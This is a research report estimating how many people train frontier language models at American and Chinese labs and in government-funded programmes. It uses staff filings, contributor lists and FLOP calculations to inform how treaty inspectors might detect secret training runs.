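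Larger clusters have more hardware failures, but software can handle much of the extra work, so the number of engineers need not grow in proportion to the number of chips. During the Gemini 2.5 run, hardware failures interrupted training several times an hour. Google had earlier lost ten minutes or more each time while the system waited for healthy machines. Its new software kept training on the remaining chips and lost only tens of seconds. Finding a chip that silently produced wrong numbers could previously take many hours, but the new system did it within a few minutes. Engineers could not have handled every interruption by hand at Google's scale, so a developer that wants a bigger cluster has to automate recovery before it can use one.

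For these reasons, the square-root pattern is unreliable beyond the range of the data. Extrapolating from V4 to a run of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP would give nearly 3,900 technical names, more than Google's entire list for Gemini 2.5. The lists give no evidence that a single run needs that many people.

The lower end of the range matters more for a treaty. Training DeepSeek-V3 took more than three times the 10²⁴ FLOP that the draft agreement would allow, and the company lists 150 technical people for it. Some of them may have done little on V3, and DeepSeek could draw on research that others had published. An inspector who expected any illegal run to have a staff as large as Google's would be looking for a team many times too large.

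## Separating the training team from the rest of the company

If a company publishes no contributor list, an estimate of its training team can start from its total staff, but only a minority of them train models. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading companies with the best recent staff figures, have grown so fast that a total from six months ago is badly out of date.

### How many people the companies employ

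Anthropic's headcount is the most reliable figure because the company disclosed it in the registration filing for its share sale. It had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), so its staff doubled about every eight months. *Anthropic* (Palazzolo, 2026), an organisation chart published by The Information, put the number at around 3,000 in May 2026. Steady growth between the filing's two dates would have brought it to about 3,700 by then, so either hiring sped up over the summer or the 3,000 figure was already out of date.

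The best recent figure for OpenAI's staff comes from the *Financial Times*, which cited two unnamed people with direct knowledge. Fortune (2026) relayed the newspaper's report in March that the company had about 4,500 employees and planned to reach about 8,000 during the year. TrueUp, a website that collects job advertisements, put the total at 7,000 by about July. Hiring at a steady pace from March to December would have brought the staff to roughly 6,000 by then, so TrueUp's figure may be too high.

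Company accounts can be more exact, but they often cover only one country. Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, reports from such accounts that OpenAI's British arm employed an average of 110 people in 2025. An inspector could use such accounts to check part of a company's declared headcount, but they wouldn't show how many of the 110 work on models.

Both companies were very small by comparison in 2023. The figures for that year used below come from Pasricha in *Pro Weekly*, a newsletter from The Information.

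| Company | Date | Employees | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | February 2023 | 375 | Press report |
| OpenAI | Late 2023 | 770 | Press report |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | about 4,500 | Press report, unnamed sources |
| OpenAI | About July 2026 | 7,000 | Jobs website |
| Anthropic | Start of 2023 | 85 | Press report |
| Anthropic | Late 2023 | 300 | Press report |
| Anthropic | End of 2024 | about 940 | Company filing |
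| Anthropic | May 2026 | about 3,000 | Press report |
| Anthropic | 30 September 2026 | about 5,300 | Company filing |

Comparable figures for the other large Western developers are harder to find. Google DeepMind, Meta's AI division and Microsoft AI are units of much bigger companies, so the parent's total headcount is almost no guide to the size of the unit. The same is now true of xAI, which Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* mentions is owned by SpaceX. The contributor lists are a better starting point for Google and Meta, but xAI publishes too little for either method.

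### What the employees do

The headcount from Anthropic's filing is a single companywide number. For OpenAI there is a rough breakdown from Unify, a company that sells software to sales teams and publishes profiles of possible customers:

| Department at OpenAI | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 1,480 | 56% |
| Business management | 233 | 9% |
| Marketing and product | 225 | 8% |
| Human resources | 212 | 8% |
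| Finance and administration | 128 | 5% |
| Sales and support | 107 | 4% |
| Operations, IT, legal and other | 274 | 10% |

This is weak evidence. The departments add up to 2,659 people, about 40% below the *Financial Times* figure, so Unify either counted earlier or missed a lot of people. Its breakdown has no research department, which can't be right for OpenAI; the researchers are presumably under engineering. The 56% is usable only if the people missing from the count have roughly the same mix of jobs as the people in it.

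Job advertisements give a second, equally rough view. Of OpenAI's 728 vacancies on TrueUp, 39% are in software engineering and 10% (73 vacancies) are in AI, so about half are technical, and one in five of those is in AI. Business operations account for 12%, marketing for 8% and sales engineering for 7%. However, vacancies show the people a company wants to hire next, and a lab may recruit its senior researchers without advertising.

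Much of the recent hiring probably has little to do with training. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was fourteen times that of a year earlier. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, reports that nearly 2,000 customers now pay the company at least $1 million a year each. Customers like that need salespeople, support engineers, security reviews and reliable servers, so the 5.6-fold growth in Anthropic's headcount since the end of 2024 doesn't show that its training team grew as much.

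Scher and colleagues estimated that the top AI companies together had around 5,000 technical staff. If 56% of employees are technical at both OpenAI and Anthropic, those two alone now have about 5,500. The older estimate is therefore too low if "technical staff" means everyone with an engineering or research job, but it may still be reasonable as a count of people who work on the models themselves.

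### From OpenAI's staff to one run

Estimating how many of a company's employees worked on a single training run means narrowing its total headcount in four steps. OpenAI is the best company to try this on because it has both a rough breakdown of staff by department and a contributor list to check the estimate against. The calculation starts from OpenAI's 4,500 employees in March 2026.

The first step is to exclude non-technical staff. The central assumption is Unify's figure that 56% of staff are technical, with a range of 50% to 65%. The low end is close to the technical share of vacancies.

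The next group to separate out is the engineers who build and run products: the ChatGPT app, the API, payment systems, and the servers that handle customer requests. The only published guide to their number is Google's list for Gemini 1.0, where 44% of the leads worked on the model. That suggests keeping 44% at this step. The low share of AI vacancies suggests a lower figure, but some of the software engineering vacancies must be for training systems, so the range used here is 30% to 60%.

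The third group does long-term research that isn't meant for the next model or two. This includes work on new architectures that may never work and safety research that doesn't directly affect the current run. There are no figures for the group's size, so the calculation assumes that 75% of the remaining people do nearer-term work, with a range of 60% to 85%.

Finally, a large lab has more than one model in progress. While one is in post-training, another may be in pretraining, and other people may be working on video, speech or smaller versions. The central assumption, also a guess, is that half of the remaining people work on any one main model, with a range of a third to 70%.

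| People left after removing | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (all employees) | 4,500 | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| Non-technical staff | 2,250 | 2,520 | 2,925 |
| Product and serving | 675 | 1,110 | 1,755 |
| Long-term research | 405 | 830 | 1,490 |
| Other models | 135 | 415 | 1,040 |

The central estimate is a concurrent team of about 415, or 9% of the company. The extremes in the last row are unlikely because they require all four assumptions to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the usual way to combine them is to take the square root of the sum of the squared logarithms of each step's possible error, which gives a range of about 230 to 680.

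OpenAI's list for GPT-5 has 470 names. Applying Meta's rule for Llama 3 to that list gives a concurrent team of about 180 to 380 people, which overlaps with the earlier estimate. This is only weak support, because OpenAI was presumably smaller when GPT-5 came out in 2025, and because anyone who knows the list can choose guesses for the estimate's last two steps that lead to a similar number. Still, the comparison suggests that the team doesn't number in the thousands.

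Applying the same 9% to Anthropic gives about 490 people on its main model in September 2026. But the percentage can't be constant. Anthropic had 85 employees at the start of 2023, and 9% of that is eight people, far too few for a company whose main business was training a model. Most of a small lab's technical staff work on the model, but as the lab acquires customers, its commercial side grows faster and the share falls. So if OpenAI reaches 8,000 employees, 9% would probably overstate the team.

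The early headcounts also give an upper bound without these assumptions. OpenAI had 375 employees in February 2023, a month before it released GPT-4, so its own team at that point could not have been larger than that, even counting lawyers and recruiters. This figure excludes people who had already left, contractors, and the Microsoft engineers who ran the computing infrastructure. Still, GPT-4 was far above the draft treaty's limit.

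The team for a comparable run may have grown since then, because post-training has become more varied. But a treaty inspector would also be interested in models other than the leading companies' biggest. Scher and colleagues list OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, a model whose parameters anyone can download, at about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a quarter of GPT-4's total and five times the proposed limit. By 2025, a run that the treaty would forbid could therefore be a side project at OpenAI, with a team much smaller than the 415 for a main model.

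### Why the modelling team stays small

The best account of how labs organise this work is Nathan Lambert's *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, an early 2025 essay in his newsletter, Interconnects. Lambert, who worked on post-training at the non-profit AI institute Ai2, draws partly on off-the-record conversations with leaders at frontier labs. He says that the core language modelling teams remain small as the companies grow. His advice covers only modelling research, and he notes that most employees of the leading AI companies do other work, which is consistent with the calculation for OpenAI.

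Lambert says this is because every improvement has to go into the same model. A lab does only a few big pretraining runs a year, so a few people have to decide which architecture and data to use in the next one. Enlarging that group seems impossible to Lambert. Post-training is more continuous, but somebody must still combine everyone's results at some point. But he says it is very easy to add people who acquire data, build evaluations or fit the model into products, because they can work without constantly consulting the core team.

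Large labs can divide some of the work. One group may develop post-training methods while others handle the model's character or the versions for business customers, and reasoning often has its own team. They also separate long-term research to protect it from the deadlines of the next release. However, Lambert advises against separating engineers too far from researchers, because the engineers build tools for the next generation of models and need to know what it will require.

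He also says extra people can make a model worse. Managers may insist that their group's contribution goes into the release, whether or not it helps, or hold up the model until their own target is met. People "doing stuff" add noise and distract from the main goal. Luan made a similar point about adding people.

Lambert gives no number for a core team at any frontier lab. He says a smaller team can still fit in one room, which suggests a few dozen people, but "small" at OpenAI could just as well mean 150. His informants are anonymous leaders, who may tend to credit success to a few talented people near them. But he has trained models himself, and his claim that some decisions can't be shared among hundreds of people is plausible even without their testimony.

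### New work and repeated work

Team size also depends on whether the project tries something new. Lambert estimates that advancing the frontier takes ten times the resources of repeating well-documented work. He gave this figure while answering questions about Tülu 3, a post-training project at Ai2 that ran from mid-July to 21 November 2024.

Tülu 3 had more than 20 authors, most of them researchers, because they had to find out which techniques worked. They evaluated about 1,000 model snapshots, hundreds of which came from experimental training runs. At least 80% of the experiments used a model with only 8 billion parameters and typically finished within a day. Lambert thinks two to four focused engineers could apply the resulting methods elsewhere. Twenty authors is five to ten times as many, so his tenfold figure for "resources" is at the top of that range. That figure may also include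 computing and time, which he doesn't separate out.

The two to four engineers would not be training a frontier model from scratch. Ai2 started with Meta's Llama 3.1 models, which Meta's staff had already pretrained. Tülu 3 also aimed at about ten evaluations, while Lambert says frontier labs use hundreds.

Even so, the distinction matters for a treaty, because the leading labs' staff numbers describe teams that are trying to beat the best existing model, while a secret project might aim only to match an older one whose developer had explained how it worked. Applying Lambert's ratio to the 150 technical names for DeepSeek-V3 gives 15 to 30 people. This estimate is speculative because nobody has shown that the ratio holds for pretraining, where people have to maintain a cluster of thousands of chips however well documented the method is. But an inspector should not treat 150 as the minimum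 team size.

### Whether the core could manage alone

Scher and colleagues describe a belief that only a few hundred people are critical to frontier development, and Lambert's account might seem to support it. One way to test this belief is to ask what would happen to a training run without the surrounding teams.

Without a data team, the core would have to do a lot of data work itself. Lambert thinks that curating data probably took most of the working hours on projects like Tülu 3, since monitoring the chips is largely idle time. He calls data the prime example of useful but unglamorous work, and says that attention to it almost always brings quick benefits. He names people willing to keep grinding through data experiments as the second-biggest bottleneck, after computing power. A core of 30 could use public datasets, but it could not also build something like the 1,800 simulated environments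 that DeepSeek made for V3.2. The run would still produce a model, but probably a weaker one.

The damage from losing the evaluation team would be harder to see. A lab chooses between hundreds of experimental versions by their scores, so if the tests are poor, the core team picks the wrong ones. Lambert warns that relying too much on a single evaluation can block progress in other areas. A small team with good judgement and published tests could still repeat a known method, but it would struggle much more to tell whether a new method was better.

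Infrastructure is different, because a large enough run can nearly stop without it. Without Google's recovery software, each hardware failure would have delayed the Gemini 2.5 run by at least ten minutes. At three failures an hour, at least half of all training time would be lost, and a run planned for three months would take at least six. With the software, the loss is about 2%. Someone has to write or buy such software. However, smaller clusters fail less often, and a run just above 10²⁴ FLOP, which would narrowly break the treaty, needs far fewer chips than Gemini did, so the problem is less severe at that scale.

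A small core therefore makes the decisions, but it relies on a larger staff to do the work. A developer can replace some of that staff by renting a cluster that another company runs, buying training examples or starting from software that others have published. The people who do this work then don't appear in the developer's headcount. If inspectors find a suspected project with thirty modellers and no data or infrastructure staff, they should ask who supplies the data and infrastructure.

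A large surrounding organisation also does not make up for a core team that works badly. Lambert suggests that Google went through reorganisations and muddled launches and took longer than its rivals to organise its training well, and that Meta still seemed to be looking for the right culture despite its talent and resources. Both companies had more engineers and computing power than almost anyone else at the time.

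## Team sizes and organisation at Chinese labs

Chinese developers have released models a few months behind the best American ones while employing far fewer people than OpenAI or Anthropic. MiniMax, a Shanghai company that makes language, video, speech and music models, ended 2025 with 415 full-time employees, fewer than the number of people Meta credits on Llama 3. Teams this small may be enough to train such models, but a low headcount can also mean that a parent company or supplier does some of the work.

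### Staff numbers from company filings

MiniMax and Beijing-based Zhipu have the firmest figures, because both listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 and now publish annual results. MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives 415 employees. The *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* from Zhipu, which is listed as Knowledge Atlas Technology, gives 1,094 permanent employees. Both companies report these totals in the management commentary, outside the audited accounts, and neither breaks them down by function there.

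According to Deep News' *Another AI Unicorn Rushes for Hong Kong IPO* (2025), MiniMax had 385 employees in September 2025, nearly 74% of them in research and development. An article on Webull, a stock-trading site, gives the same proportion for Zhipu in June 2025. If those proportions still held in December, MiniMax then had about 310 research and development staff and Zhipu about 810.

| Lab | Kind of organisation | Best figure | What it counts |
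|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Company founded out of a hedge fund | 270 | Technical names, V4 list |
| Moonshot | Start-up | 168 | All names, Kimi K2 list |
| Qwen | Team inside Alibaba | 177 | All names, Qwen3 list |
| MiniMax | Listed company | about 310 | Research and development staff, end of 2025 |
| Zhipu | Listed company | about 810 | Research and development staff, end of 2025 |

A lab's research and development staff can be larger than the team that trains any one model. At MiniMax, one director leads research on language models and another leads work on visual models, and the company also makes speech and music models. If half of its 310 research and development staff work on language, which is a guess, that team has about 155 people. This is close to the 150 technical staff named for DeepSeek-V3 and the 168 people named for Kimi K2.

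Zhipu's larger staff probably reflects its business more than its models. It earned 74% of its 2025 revenue by installing models on customers' computers, which takes more work per customer than selling access over the internet. Some of the engineers who adapt models for customers may count as research and development staff.

Zhipu's headcount also changed a lot within a year. According to a summary labelled "AI generated" on the page of Caixin Global's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to 640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025), the company cut its staff from nearly 1,000 to around 800 by mid-2025. The financial data site Stock Analysis still listed 883 employees in January 2026 on its page *Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company Limited (HKG:2513)* (2026).

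### How the labs organise the work

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades using computer models. Liang Wenfeng founded both. Fortune (2025) reported that High-Flyer's team began buying and building systems of Nvidia chips in 2019, well before most Chinese firms. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, a translated interview with Liang, reports that High-Flyer had 10,000 A100s, an older Nvidia AI chip, and was the only company outside the technology giants with so many. DeepSeek therefore started with a large cluster and people who knew how to run one.

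In the 2024 interview, Liang described a lab with very little hierarchy, where researchers chose their own problems, recruited any colleagues who were interested, and used the training cluster without asking for approval. Once an idea looked promising, management assigned people and chips to it. Liang's example was multi-head latent attention, a method that reduces the memory a model needs while it produces text. It began as one young researcher's personal interest, and a team then spent months making it work.

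This is a founder's description of his own company, from a time when it credited only about 100 technical people. It fits Lambert's account better than it first seems to, because many people could try ideas but management still decided which ones got serious resources. For a treaty, open access to the cluster matters more than the lack of titles. If anyone in a lab can use the machines and join any project, most of the technical staff will know roughly how large the runs are.

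Moonshot, a Beijing start-up founded in 2023, was still private at the end of 2025, so the contributor list for Kimi K2 is a better guide to its team than any company filing. Moonshot's report gives 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens. At the usual 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, pretraining took about 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (15.5 × 10¹²) = 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than for DeepSeek-V3.

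Qwen's team is harder to isolate because it belongs to Alibaba, which employs more than 100,000 people and runs one of China's largest cloud businesses. The 177 names for Qwen3 exclude nearly all of those employees. Such a team can also reuse a lot of work done elsewhere. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a version of Qwen3 that also handles images and video. Its developers started from the finished Qwen3 text models, continued training Google's published SigLIP-2 model to process images, and adapted DeepStack, a published technique, to connect the image and text models.

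The Qwen team also used its older models to replace a lot of manual work. These models wrote image captions, read documents, and helped label 30 million samples of text in pictures without human annotation. Some of the raw material was internal, including 4 million documents and more than a million photographs with text in many languages, and may have come from other parts of Alibaba.

Projects like this could still matter to an inspector. The largest Qwen3-VL model has 22 billion active parameters, and the team trained it in full on about 2.1 trillion tokens, which takes roughly 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP. The draft agreement would allow only 10²³ FLOP for additional training of an existing model.

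The size of ByteDance's Seed team is hard to estimate for the same reason as Qwen's, because ByteDance, which created TikTok, has a huge staff. StepFun, a Shanghai start-up, is closer to MiniMax, because its total staff would at least set an upper limit on the size of its training team.

### The Hoover study of DeepSeek's authors

The most detailed study of who works at a Chinese lab is *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), from the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford University. It traces where the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's five main papers up to early 2025 had studied and worked, using the institutions recorded for them in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research publications. An update in June 2026 added the papers on V3.2 and V4 (Hoover Institution, 2026).

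| | 2025 study | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known institutions | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Ever at an American institution | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Authors of every paper | 31 | 31 |

Most of those who went to the United States did not stay long. In the first study, 31 of the 49 had spent just one year there, and only 15 of the 201 authors were currently at an American institution. In the update, 70% of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China. Zegart and Johnston conclude that China can now train frontier researchers without American help, and that the United States fails to keep many of those it trains.

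They also dispute the common view that DeepSeek's staff were inexperienced. The median DeepSeek author had 249 citations, compared with 338 for the people credited on OpenAI's o1, so the two groups look broadly similar. But citations to DeepSeek's own papers count towards its authors' totals, so the totals partly reflect DeepSeek's success. The median had risen to 681 by the update, and the Hoover Institution attributes part of the rise to how quickly other researchers took up DeepSeek's 2025 work.

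The career histories are less reliable than the percentages suggest, because a catalogue can easily merge people who share a name. The American institutions recorded for DeepSeek's authors include Pfizer, a cancer centre in Houston and a children's hospital in Boston, which are unlikely employers for so many language model engineers. Liang himself appears in the records as having moved back and forth between China and the United States. Yet 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), another translated interview, describes High-Flyer as the exception among China's top quantitative funds because its founders had not come from American or European funds.

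Such mix-ups would mostly add foreign institutions to the records of people who had never left China, so the true share with purely Chinese careers could be higher than 54%. It could also be lower, because OpenAlex records where people were only when they published and so misses someone who took a master's degree abroad and published nothing there. The update also lacks institutions for 24% of the authors, up from 10% in the first study. The finding that about half of DeepSeek's authors trained and worked only in China seems sound, but small changes between the two studies mean little.

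Zegart and Johnston call the 31 people who wrote every paper the "Key Team". This number is an unreliable measure of the size of DeepSeek's core because it depends heavily on one paper. The paper on DeepSeek-Coder-V2, a model for programming, had only 39 authors, so nobody else could be in the Key Team. The count would exclude an engineer who ran the cluster for every main model but did not work on the programming model, and anyone who joined after the first paper in January 2024.

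The update's 31 must be the same people as before, since anyone credited on all seven papers was also credited on the first five. Some may have left DeepSeek, which also credits former staff. The first study found that 14 of them had purely Chinese careers, but the update found only 10. Four could have taken posts abroad in the meantime, but corrections or new errors in OpenAlex are more likely.

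DeepSeek's contributor list for R1, the reasoning model it built on V3, is a better guide to the size of one project's core team. It marks 18 of 194 people as core contributors. They started from a finished pretrained model, so 18 is too low an estimate for a whole training run.

### DeepSeek's team at the treaty limit

Zegart and Johnston also record team sizes and contributor roles for DeepSeek's earliest models, which were trained with close to 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft agreement's limit. These records are more useful than the contributor lists for V3.2 and V4 for estimating how small an illegal project could be.

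| Model | Date | Technical names | Pretraining FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM (larger version) | January 2024 | 86 | 8.0 × 10²³ |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 107 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 150 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

The first paper lists 86 authors. DeepSeek separately credited another 53 people in annotation, business, compliance and design, so the 86 were presumably all researchers and engineers. The FLOP figures use the same rule as before, with 67 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens for the first model, and 21 billion active parameters and 8.1 trillion tokens for V2.

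The DeepSeek-V2 paper lists 107 technical contributors, which is almost exactly at the limit. The concurrent team was about 85 people if 80% of them worked on the model at any one time, the top of the range that Meta's rule gives for Llama 3. DeepSeek was also developing new methods at the time, including multi-head latent attention, so a team that copied V2 today would have less to work out.

### Why the teams are small

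The estimate of about 220 people working on V4 at one time is roughly half the central estimate of 415 for OpenAI, so the gap in team size is smaller than it looks.

Chinese labs build on each other's published work and on foreign work. Moonshot describes Kimi K2's architecture as similar to DeepSeek-V3's. Moonshot and Zhipu both use DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, and both have adapted Muon, a training procedure that the American researcher Keller Jordan and others published in 2024. DeepSeek made smaller versions of R1 from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama.

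It is less clear how many people a lab saves by reusing a published design. Moonshot lists 168 names for Kimi K2, and DeepSeek lists 150 for V3, which used nearly the same FLOP. The two companies may credit people differently, but these counts don't suggest a large saving. One possible reason is that a lab that copies an architecture still has to prepare the data, run the cluster and do its own post-training.

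Counts of MiniMax staff leave out the engineers who maintain the chips it uses, because the company avoids owning hardware and rents its computing from cloud companies. MiniMax spent $253 million on research and development in 2025, while pay for all its employees came to $84 million. Even if every employee had worked in research, two thirds of the research and development spending would have gone on other things. MiniMax names cloud services for training as the main reason this spending rose from 2024. One of its five largest suppliers is a group of Alibaba subsidiaries.

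Zhipu also buys most of its computing as a service. It has academic help too. The company came out of a research group at Tsinghua University, according to its *Environmental, Social and Governance Report* (2026), and Webull's article credits Zhipu's 500 leading papers jointly to its core researchers and an academic advisory team. DeepSeek had help from the fund High-Flyer. A visitor to DeepSeek's headquarters wrote that the company had operated out of the fund until fairly recently. The visitor later deleted the post, but quadruple, a user of the forum Hacker News, had copied it. This evidence is thin, and some of the fund's engineers may already be on DeepSeek's lists.

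Chinese teams do rely on outside staff, but that can't explain why they are smaller than OpenAI's, because OpenAI relied on Microsoft in the same way. It does help explain the much larger gap with Google, whose list includes infrastructure staff. A small team doesn't need a large parent company either. MiniMax has none and makes four kinds of model with about 310 research and development staff.

DeepSeek's technical efficiency is well documented. Training V2 cost 42.5% less than training the company's previous large model, and V2 performed better. But this efficiency saves chips, and reduces the number of people needed only indirectly. The evidence that a flat organisation lets fewer people do the same work comes mostly from Liang, and nobody has compared similar labs with different structures.

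The evidence therefore supports published work and rented infrastructure better than organisation as reasons for the small teams, but it does not show how much each contributes. DeepSeek also has fewer products to support than OpenAI. A secret government project could use the published methods as easily as Moonshot did. But it would still need infrastructure staff, and an inspector should add them to any estimate based on a Chinese lab's list.

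### Whether staff can speak to outsiders

A small team has fewer potential whistleblowers, and Chinese staff may find it harder to reach anyone abroad. In early 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had issued guidance, short of a formal ban, telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. Soon afterwards, *The Information* reported that some DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad freely and that High-Flyer was holding their passports. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and the rules may have changed since.

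Restrictions like these would weaken the draft agreement's offer of asylum, because a person without a passport can't easily leave to accept it. They matter less for interviews, which inspectors could hold in China. Location adds to the problem, since all but 11 of MiniMax's full-time employees work in eastern or northern China. About half of DeepSeek's authors have no recorded career outside the country, so they probably have fewer foreign colleagues they know well enough to approach.

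On paper, MiniMax's policy forbids retaliation and lets employees report to regulators regardless of their confidentiality agreements, but only in accordance with applicable law. A report to foreign inspectors would qualify only if China wrote the treaty's protections into its own law.

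## Teams in government-funded model programmes

A government that wanted a secret training run could build its own team or use a company's. Several governments have already funded language models openly, and these projects show what a state-backed team can do. Three of them each list between 65 and 102 names. All of the projects used much less computing power than the leading companies did at the time.

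### How large the programmes were

Switzerland's Apertus has the fullest records of its team. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) credit 102 people in *Apertus*: a core team of 17, 70 contributors, 12 advisers and three leads. Two of the advisers work for a law firm, which leaves about 100 people in technical roles. Training the larger of the two Apertus models took an estimated 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice as much as DeepSeek-V3.

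K2-Horizon is a fleet of six models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, a state university in Abu Dhabi. Han and colleagues name 94 people, two of them project managers. By the usual rule for estimating training compute, the six models took about 9.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total. Half of that went into a model with only 32 billion parameters, because all of them are active for every token. The flagship has 375 billion parameters but took 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

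South Korea has run its programme as a competition between companies. It began in June 2025 with five teams and is down to three, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage, according to Nam's *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (2026). Of the three, only LG's team has a count here. The reference list of *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a paper about a Korean web-browsing test, shows 65 authors for LG's report on its K-EXAONE model. The other two teams' reports give the figures needed to calculate training FLOP. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives 33 billion active parameters and 8.5 trillion tokens, and Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives 15 billion active parameters and about 12 trillion tokens.

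| Model | Developer | Public support | Names | Training FLOP | Commercial run for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022) | BigScience, an international research project | Time on a French public supercomputer | 35 major contributors, many others | 3.9 × 10²³ | Google's PaLM, 7 times larger |
| Falcon-180B (2023) | Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi | Government institute | – | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | GPT-4, 6 times |
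| Apertus (2025) | Two Swiss universities and the national computing centre | Time on a Swiss public supercomputer | 102 | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | Grok-3, 70 times |
| K-EXAONE (2026) | LG AI Research | Korean competition | 65 | – | – |
| Solar Open 2 (2026) | Upstage | Korean competition | – | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | Grok-3, 430 times |
| A.X K2 (2026) | SK Telecom and partners | Korean competition, ministry grant | – | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | Grok-3, 270 times |
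| K2-Horizon (2026) | University in Abu Dhabi | State university | 94 | 4.6 × 10²⁴ (largest run) | Grok-3, 100 times |

The compute gap between public projects and the largest commercial runs has grown a lot. In 2022 and 2023, the largest commercial runs used six or seven times as much compute as public projects, and by 2025 the largest used 70 times as much as Apertus. The ratios for 2026 are too low because they use Grok-3, which dates from early 2025, as the largest commercial run. If the largest run now uses 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is a guess, it uses over 400 times as much compute as K2-Horizon's largest run and nearly 1,900 times as much as Solar Open 2.

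The gap in ability is probably smaller. Han and colleagues compared their flagship with four open models released around the same time. It came first or second on most tests of coding and of long tasks with tools, but was clearly weaker on expert-level science. More important for the draft treaty, every run in the table with a FLOP figure, apart from BLOOM's, is above the 10²⁴ limit. States can therefore already use teams of about 100 listed people to train models that the treaty would forbid.

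The most striking case is K2-Horizon, whose team did about three quarters as much training as DeepSeek did for V4, with a third as many credited contributors. Some of the difference in team size may come from DeepSeek's generous crediting, and DeepSeek also did more original work. K2-Horizon's dense models copy their basic dimensions from Alibaba's Qwen3, and its larger models follow a DeepSeek design.

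Automation also helps a small team manage pretraining. Only 18 of the 94 people are listed under pretraining methods and infrastructure, and that number covers all six models. During the flagship run, a program checked the model's prediction error every half hour and restarted training from an earlier saved copy if the error had jumped. The flagship's pretraining went back to an earlier copy 40 times, including restarts for hardware faults and other causes.

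### BigScience and its thousand participants

BigScience had the most participants of any project in the table and used the least computing. The AI company Hugging Face organised it in 2021 and 2022, and more than a thousand researchers took part, mostly as volunteers. French research agencies gave it computing time worth an estimated €3 million on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris. The resulting model, BLOOM, had 176 billion parameters and trained on 366 billion tokens, using 384 chips for about three and a half months.

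*BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) lists 35 major contributors first and sorts the others by working group, such as the dataset group. The 35 are a better guide to the size of the team than the project's thousand participants, because anyone interested could join and many people worked on data governance, ethics or particular languages, work that a secret project could leave out.

The same caution applies to Apertus on a smaller scale. Some of the 102 people worked on the pretraining data, which covers 1,811 languages, and on removing documents from websites whose owners had opted out, including from older collections. Academics also tend to have teaching or other research. Meta's rule for Llama 3 would give a concurrent team of 40 to 80 for 100 technical names, and Apertus was probably near the bottom of that range.

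### Universities, companies and computing centres

Researchers at EPFL and ETH Zurich, Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, designed Apertus and wrote its training code. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) provided and maintained Alps, a machine with 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips. Fifteen of the 102 people credited were from CSCS. All 17 members of the core team came from the universities.

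The researchers and the centre's engineers had to work closely together. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli et al., 2026) describes a new mathematical function that the researchers had built into every layer of the model. The function stopped the job from running at scale, so the centre's engineers wrote a working version and then made it about 20% faster. They also traced crashes to faults in the operating system and the chip drivers. A university team without such engineers would have needed to hire them.

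Companies do nearly all the model work in South Korea, while the state supplies money and chips and evaluates the results. 안 and 서 (2026) report in *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지* that SK Telecom credits the other companies and institutions in its consortium for its success, so a count of SK Telecom's own staff would miss some of the people involved.

Computing power seems to have limited SK Telecom more than the supply of data did. The company planned A.X K2 around 70 days on 512 of Nvidia's B200 chips. It had about 16 trillion tokens of candidate data but only enough computing power to train on half of them. Much of its English web text came from a dataset Nvidia had already published, which saved its staff a lot of collecting.

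### Who sees a job on a shared machine

A public supercomputer has many users, so more outsiders notice a large run than at a company's own data centre. Apertus ran on up to 4,096 chips, 38% of those in Alps, over several months. Coles and colleagues mention at least four groups outside the model team that came into contact with the project:

- **The centre's staff** moved machines from other uses to the project when it needed to meet a deadline. Screens around the offices showed the progress of the training.
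- **Engineers from suppliers** helped find a network fault that got worse as more machines took part. Some of them must have known roughly how large the job was.
- **Other scientists** had trouble using the shared storage while the team converted its text into tokens.
- **Internet providers** raised alarms because the project's web crawling looked like an attack meant to overload websites.

These groups learned very different amounts about the training run. An internet provider could see heavy traffic from CSCS but had no reason to connect it with a training run, and a biologist who noticed slow storage might have assumed there was a fault. The centre's engineers and some of the suppliers' engineers knew much more.

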